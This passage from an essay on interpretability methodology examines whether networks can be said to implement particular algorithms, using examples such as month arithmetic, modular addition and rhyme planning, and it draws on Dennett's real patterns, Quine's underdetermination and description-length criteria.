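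The two procedures have different intermediate steps, so researchers can distinguish them by intervening on the model's state. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, with maps restricted to selecting a set of perpendicular directions, to find where the model combines its inputs. They found the same layer for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. Then they copied the relevant part of the model's state from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem. If the model had gone around a circle of 12, the copied state should have stood for 2 or February. Instead, the model tended to output 14. Across all the questions about months, it gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting those where it added an extra 100, and it never named a month. Copying the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months made it answer "February".

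For questions that the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October (a sum of 30), the copied state still produced the right sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

A probe alone would have been misleading here. With one, Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the word "August", but at the final position, where the model combines the inputs, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until several layers after the addition. In the layer that adds, they found 28 units, about 0.2% of its hidden units, in groups that follow circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and other values suited to decimal numbers.

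Even this result leaves some details open. To change the model's answers by moving its state around these circles, Feucht and colleagues had to make the change ten times as strong as the model's own values, which suggests that later layers use more than the circles. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns against speaking of "the" addition circuit, because the model adds through parallel computations that are each ambiguous and give a definite answer only when combined. This is compatible with the claim that the model adds in tens, which describes what the units do together. It is also unclear whether those units rotate, average or rely on stored patterns. Hidden units in Llama multiply two quantities as part of their normal operation, so a clock would be easier to build there than in a network with plain ReLU units, but further experiments are needed to show whether training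 builds one.

### Sorting a new network

We can apply Botha's requirement of unique identifiability to each of these accounts by imagining a researcher who must decide, by a rule fixed in advance, whether a new network uses the named algorithm.

The claim that a model counts months by adding in tens passes this test most clearly. A researcher can copy the model's state into an addition problem and see whether the answer is 14 or 2. A similar check could work for Anthropic's two paths, since disabling the exact path should produce answers of about the right size with the wrong last digit. The researcher would first need a rule for finding the features that make up each path, and different dictionaries may divide them differently.

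For modular addition, a researcher can determine whether a network uses circles and how many frequencies it has, which gives the abstract algorithm some definite limits. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with a single hidden layer and no learned code for the inputs use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers in the modular system, far more than their algorithm calls for. These networks clearly don't implement the algorithm if its definition includes the number of frequencies, but without that condition almost any network that adds using waves will qualify.

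Clocks and pizzas are definite as formulas, and a network that exactly followed either would be easy to classify, but trained networks often fall between them. Zhong and colleagues gave 0.4 as the value of distance irrelevance that typically separates the two, but a network at 0.39 need not work differently from one at 0.41. A researcher could leave out the name and report how much the score depends on the distance between the inputs, without losing anything, because that number is more informative about the network than either label.

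For shuffles, a researcher can try to prove the network's accuracy from the proposed explanation. A successful proof is strong evidence that the explanation covers most of what the network does, but a failed attempt doesn't show whether it does.

"A collection of heuristics" is the hardest of these descriptions to apply. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 counts as a heuristic, but a network that uses a clock also has to read the clock's final position, and units like this could do that. To tell the two apart, someone would have to say which patterns count as heuristics and what a network with a general procedure would do differently, perhaps on pairs of numbers that none of the patterns cover. The claim that a language model uses a clock is also hard to distinguish from the heuristics account until someone tests how the model combines its inputs.

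## What to conclude when several descriptions pass every test

Suppose a language model is writing the second line of a rhyming couplet. Before it writes the first word of that line, researchers find a state associated with "night", and the line ends in "night". When they replace this state with the one associated with "kite", the model writes a different line that ends in "kite". One researcher reports that the model plans its rhymes. Another says that the state only makes words that often occur near "night" more likely, until the model writes "night" itself.

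Both descriptions fit every result so far. The researchers might conclude that each is only a useful summary, that a better experiment will decide between them, that only what they share is real, that both are real, or that the simpler or more explanatory one is right.

### Useful summaries

On the most skeptical view, "the model plans" is a convenient summary of what the model does, and there is no plan inside it. Physicists treat the Earth and the moon as if the mass of each were at a single point, its center of gravity. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, quotes the philosopher Peter Smith, who thought statements about such points were useful simplifications but strictly speaking false. Egan's view is milder, since she treats only the content of internal states as a gloss.

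Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, draws a pessimistic conclusion from Quine's "gavagai" example. He argues that nobody can state the rules by which people apply words like "wolf", and that the same is true of networks. He compares an interpretation of a network to a map, which is useful only because it leaves things out, and expects we will never have more than partial, rough interpretations.

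Demichelis gives good reasons to think that no short description of a network is complete, but an incomplete description can still be right about what it includes. A skeptic also has to explain why some short descriptions work in situations they weren't designed for. For example, the claim that Llama counts months by adding in tens correctly predicted that a state copied from a question about August would produce "14" in an addition problem. That success is hard to explain if the model does nothing like adding in tens.

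The skeptic can answer that some methods succeed too easily. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, describe critics who compare language models to epicycles, the circles on circles Ptolemy used to predict planets' motions. With enough circles, an astronomer can fit almost any path, so a good fit reveals little about how planets move. A flexible enough alignment map can likewise fit almost any algorithm to a network. This answer is convincing when researchers chose the map to make their description succeed, but less convincing in the case of the months, because Feucht and colleagues allowed only a restricted kind of map and tested the copied state in a different kind of question.

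A skeptic would want the first researcher to write that the model behaves *as if* it planned its rhymes, and to say for which poems that description predicts the result. Skepticism becomes harder to defend each time a description that researchers fixed in advance predicts the outcome of a new kind of intervention and rival descriptions don't.

### Waiting for a better experiment

Chomsky answered Quine that linguists face only the underdetermination found in every science, and one can say the same about rival descriptions of a network. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) warn against treating the limits of current research as limits in principle, which they call the "As Good As It Gets Assumption". Their example is Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's 1988 critique of an early network that formed past tenses. Much of the critique concerned Wickelphones, the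 odd units of sound that the network used. This criticism was valid about that network but did not apply to neural networks in general.

A single new sentence can sometimes distinguish two rules. Suppose a network learns to turn "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?" It may have learned to move the first helping verb to the front, or to move the helping verb of the main clause. These rules agree on every simple sentence. But for "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" and the second gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" In 2018, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that networks trained to form questions had learned a rule based on word order, as Futrell and Mahowald recount. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same data to train language models with a more realistic objective, which learned the rule based on clauses.

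Details of how a system is built can also help us choose between descriptions. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, imagine someone trying to work out the rules of chess by watching people play. The pieces in the front row are all the same size and shape, which suggests that they all move the same way. This clue is useful even though chess can be played with other objects, such as coconuts.

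Researchers studying the rhyming model could look for a similar clue. If the model plans, the state for "night" should favor words that lead up to it, such as "into the". If the state is a hint, it should also favor words that often occur near "night", such as "moon", even when they make it harder to end the line with "night".

No experiment can distinguish between some descriptions, such as "count" and "at least one" in the exclusive-or network. An optimist can reply that nobody has shown this to be true of rival accounts of a large model. Méloux and colleagues counted tens of thousands of explanations that had passed particular tests, and further tests might eliminate many of them.

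A proof that two descriptions agree about every intervention would refute the optimist's claim that some experiment can decide between those two. Without such a proof, the optimist can always say that the decisive experiment has not yet been done. A researcher who relies on this optimism when reporting finding a plan in a network should therefore name the rival description, say which result would favor it, and call the report provisional until someone has run the experiment.

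### What the descriptions share

Two surveyors map the same town using different grids. The first puts the school at (0, 0) and the church at (3, 4). The second rotates the grid a quarter turn and shifts it, so the school is at (10, 10) and the church at (6, 13). Every coordinate differs, but both surveyors calculate that the buildings are 5 units apart. We would naturally call the distance a fact about the town and the coordinates partly the surveyor's choice. One could likewise say that the only real things in a network are those on which all the successful descriptions agree.

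In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, the philosophers James Ladyman and Ryan Nefdt argue that language models are good models of certain aspects of language insofar as they capture its modal structure, which is roughly what can and can't happen in it. Quite different systems can share such a structure.

The exclusive-or network that counts shows how much this leaves. Its hidden state is a pair of numbers, which the two researchers describe differently:

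| Inputs on | "Count" and "both" | "At least one" and "both" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| One | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Two | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |

The descriptions agree that the network has three states, that it doesn't record which input is on when only one is, and that one of its quantities is "both". This is a substantial claim, and it is false of the other exclusive-or network, which has the same hidden state when neither input is on as when both are.

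But the more descriptions we admit, the less they have in common. If we allow every invertible linear map, then (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) can become the corners of any triangle with one corner at (0, 0). "Both" is then only one of many possible coordinates, and the descriptions share only the three separate states and the output for each. Descriptions of the network that copies three numbers and then adds them share even less, because algorithms with quite different intermediate steps all fit it. These algorithms share only the inputs and the sum, so a claim about the network's algorithm becomes only a claim about its function.

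Physicists face a similar choice, but their laws determine which changes of coordinates make no difference. A defender of this view could use the network's equations in the same way. Under a ReLU network's equations, one can renumber or rescale the hidden units but generally not mix them, which would favor "count". But this is a weak reason to favor it in the exclusive-or network, where the ReLU in $h_1$ has no effect. The equations help, but people still have to decide which parts of them matter.

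A researcher who accepts this view would report that a state present before the line begins controls the line's last word, but would not call that state a "plan", because the two descriptions of the rhyming model don't share that word. If a new description passed every test but lacked a feature that the earlier ones shared, the researcher would remove that feature from the report.

### Several patterns at once

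Dennett defended a "mild realism" about beliefs, between the view that they are structures in the brain and the view that they don't exist, and illustrated it with pictures made of dots. One picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the whole looks like a bar code. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule for drawing it takes far fewer. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

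The rule doesn't have to be exact, because the sender can add a list of exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits. If the rule takes 100 bits, a picture with 50 exceptions takes about 600, which is still fewer than the 900 needed to send every dot. If the color of every dot is random, the rule doesn't shorten the description, and by Dennett's standard the bar code is no longer there.

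Several patterns can meet this standard at once. Suppose Ann sees bars that start at the first dot of each row, while Ben sees the same bars one dot farther to the right. Their rules disagree about nine dots in each row, or 90 in all. If 45 of those dots, chosen at random, fit Ann's rule and the other 45 fit Ben's, each of them needs about 550 bits to describe the picture. Both patterns are real, even though the dots Ann calls noise are the ones that fit Ben's rule.

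A third observer could do better than either by saying that the bars have ragged edges and sending the 90 doubtful dots one by one, which takes about 190 bits in total. So it is sometimes best to give a description without choosing between two rival patterns. For the network that copies three numbers, such a description is "it adds all three at once".

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, allows a program to have several algorithms for a different reason. His example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. One version leaves open how to find each remainder, and another finds it by repeated subtraction (48 − 18 = 30, 30 − 18 = 12). Every program that follows the subtraction version also follows the general one, but not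 the other way around. The two descriptions are compatible because one adds detail to the other. Ann and Ben's patterns are not related in this way, and neither are "plan" and "hint".

An obvious complaint about Dennett's standard is that it is too easy to meet, since a long record has many descriptions slightly shorter than the full list. Dennett excluded the most trivial kind, such as naming a picture "F" and sending just that letter, which works only if the receiver already knows which picture has that name. A system that could name every possible picture of 900 dots would need names as long as the dot-by-dot list. The length of a description therefore has to include whatever the receiver needs to interpret it. An alignment map that works as a lookup table also fails, because the table counts toward the length and is at least as long as the record.

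That still leaves many patterns, and a mild realist can accept this and say that only some are worth studying. Dennett's example was his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a center of gravity, but it has no scientific use.

On this view, the researcher may report that the model plans, as long as they state how much of the model's behavior counts as noise under that description and don't claim to have ruled out the hint. Someone could refute the report by showing that the description, together with its exceptions and its map, is no shorter than the raw record of what the model did.

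### A debate about grammar in language models

Writing in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Futrell and Mahowald apply Dennett's idea to grammar. They think linguistic theory describes real patterns in the language of both people and language models, even if its rules don't correspond to any particular circuit in a brain or a network.

In their commentary *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman raise concerns about how well formal linguistics and language technology converge. Futrell and Mahowald report in their response that Nefdt and Ladyman also question whether the patterns are in the language or in the head, and whether Futrell and Mahowald's account puts the simple and complex levels in the wrong order. Nefdt and Ladyman's example is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid turn on and off according to a few simple rules and produce complicated patterns, so the simple theory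 describes the bottom level and the complexity appears above it. Futrell and Mahowald's account instead has a messy mechanism at the bottom and a tidy grammar on top.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that belief is a better comparison. As Dennett pointed out, people believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. Probably no state in their heads corresponds to this belief, but attributing it to them helps us predict what they will say. They conclude that a pattern can explain behavior without matching any single mechanism.

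On this defense, a rule of grammar doesn't need a matching mechanism, so failing to find one is no evidence against the rule. But then the rule's success is no evidence about what happens inside the network. In Quine's terms, the grammar might fit the model's behavior without guiding it. A rule may greatly shorten the record of what a model writes without shortening the record of its activations, so researchers should say which record they mean.

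The philosopher Raphaël Millière is more hopeful about finding mechanisms. In the title of his commentary, which begins *Keeping it real*, Millière (2026) claims that language models implement algorithms to solve linguistic tasks. According to Futrell and Mahowald, he sympathizes with their account of patterns but thinks they may undersell interpretability research, which he expects to test in detail what algorithms networks learn.

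They share his enthusiasm but say they are "perhaps more skeptical" than he is about "how clean the answers will be", and suggest that linguists may have to become more comfortable with "shades of gray". One reason is that networks spread their computations over many units, and they add that brains don't contain circuits that exactly implement a tidy algorithm either. Another is that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there, as Sutter and colleagues showed.

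"Shades of gray" could mean that a network only approximates each algorithm, or that no fact determines which algorithm it uses. Futrell and Mahowald's reasons mainly support the first reading. Under that reading, there can still be a definite fact about how closely the network approximates each algorithm.

McCoy's commentary on Futrell and Mahowald gives the example of a network that he and his colleagues trained on many languages chosen to reflect a linguistic theory about syllables, so that it would have the theory's biases. It could then learn a new language's syllable pattern from 100 examples, whereas standard networks needed 20,000. But with far more data it could also learn languages that the theory says are impossible, so it matched the theory only approximately, even though the researchers knew which theory they had put in. McCoy suggests that one could call the network graded at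 Marr's algorithmic level and discrete at the computational level.

### The shortest description

Another option is to choose the simplest description. Seiller offers a precise version. He defines an algorithm as a diagram of steps, each labeled with an operation on data, and says that a program implements it if one can build the program by replacing each step with code that performs the operation. On this definition, the complete list of a network's calculations could count as an algorithm. Seiller thinks that this misses the point of the word, because an algorithm should be short and intelligible. He therefore says that a program $P$ has a *succinct* algorithm only if it implements some algorithm $A$ with

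$$\text{size}(A)\le f(\text{size}(P)),\qquad \frac{f(n)}{n}\to 0.$$

The second condition means the algorithm must be a smaller and smaller fraction of the program as programs get larger. Seiller leaves the choice of $f$ open, and the choice makes a large difference. For a program of a million symbols, $f(n)=\sqrt n$ allows an algorithm of up to 1,000 symbols, while $f(n)=n/\log_2 n$ allows about 50,000.

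Seiller argues that most large programs have no succinct algorithm, because there are far fewer short descriptions than large programs. There are $2^{100}$ programs of 100 bits but fewer than $2^{51}$ descriptions of 50 bits or less. Even if every description produced a different program, fewer than one program in 500 trillion would have such a description. He concludes that we shouldn't expect succinct algorithms in networks with generic weights.

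Trained networks aren't generic, however. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) reports evidence that training creates repeated structure in the weights, which makes them easier to compress. This is encouraging, but compressed weights are not yet an algorithm anyone can follow. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) similarly points out that creating a .zip file doesn't require understanding the text in it.

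### Choosing a language

The length of a description depends on which operations the language provides. We can see this by counting the steps in the two descriptions of the exclusive-or network:

| Operations available in one step | "Count" minus twice "both" | "At least one" minus "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums, followed by ReLU where needed | 3 | 4 |
| Plus, minus, AND, OR | 4 | 3 |

In the first language, "count", "both" and the output each take one step, while "at least one" takes an extra step because it is "count" minus "both". In the second, OR gives "at least one" in one step, but subtracting "both" twice takes two. Each researcher can therefore claim to have the simpler description.

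Seiller's definition leaves the same choice open. He allows any set of operations on the data and says the best choice depends on one's purpose. If the set includes "produce the next word exactly as this model does", the model has an algorithm with one step. His counting argument avoids this only because he fixes in advance how algorithms become programs. Dennett's rule about names suggests solving the problem by choosing a general set of operations before looking at the network and counting the length of any operations added later.

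Mathematicians have a partial answer to the problem of language. The Kolmogorov complexity $K_U(w)$ of a string $w$ is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a general-purpose machine $U$. For any other such machine $V$,

$$|K_U(w)-K_V(w)|\le c,$$

where $c$ doesn't depend on the string, because one can always add a program that translates between the machines. If translation in either direction takes 1,000 bits, changing machines might reverse an advantage of 50 bits but not one of a million. The choice of language therefore matters least when one description is enormously longer than its rival, and most in close cases. There is a further problem, which *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* explains: no procedure can compute this complexity for every string. Researchers can show that one description is shorter than another, but they can't in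 general show that it is the shortest.

The philosopher Millhouse has proposed a stricter test than Dennett's. As Geometry Matters summarizes it, the more complex an interpretation a pattern requires, the less likely the pattern is to be real. This test counts against complicated alignment maps without a cutoff like Seiller's $f$, but we still need a language in which to measure the interpretation's complexity.

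Perhaps we should measure a description's length in terms of the network's own operations, since these are the steps it performs. That would favor "count" in the small network. In a large model, though, "rhyme" and "last word" have no short expression as weighted sums, so the rule might favor descriptions that nobody can use. The shortest description can also be false. In the example by Leask and colleagues, training a sparse autoencoder favors a single "blue square" feature even though the network represents blue and square separately.

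McGrath and Russin suggest a different guide, which they trace to Quine, that we should believe in whatever our explanations cannot do without. Pawns share no physical property, but nobody could explain a game of chess without mentioning them. This guide doesn't help with "count" and "at least one", because either can replace the other, so neither is indispensable. It could help with the rhymes, because if only a plan explains why the model chooses words that lead up to "night", that is a good reason to say the model has one.

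A researcher who reports a plan because it is the simplest account should choose the description language before comparing accounts, and should count the map between each account and the network, along with any exceptions, in the account's length. Repeating the comparison in a second language would also be sensible. If the accounts rank differently there, the evidence doesn't favor the plan. A more serious problem would be finding that the shortest description is often wrong for networks whose algorithm researchers already know.
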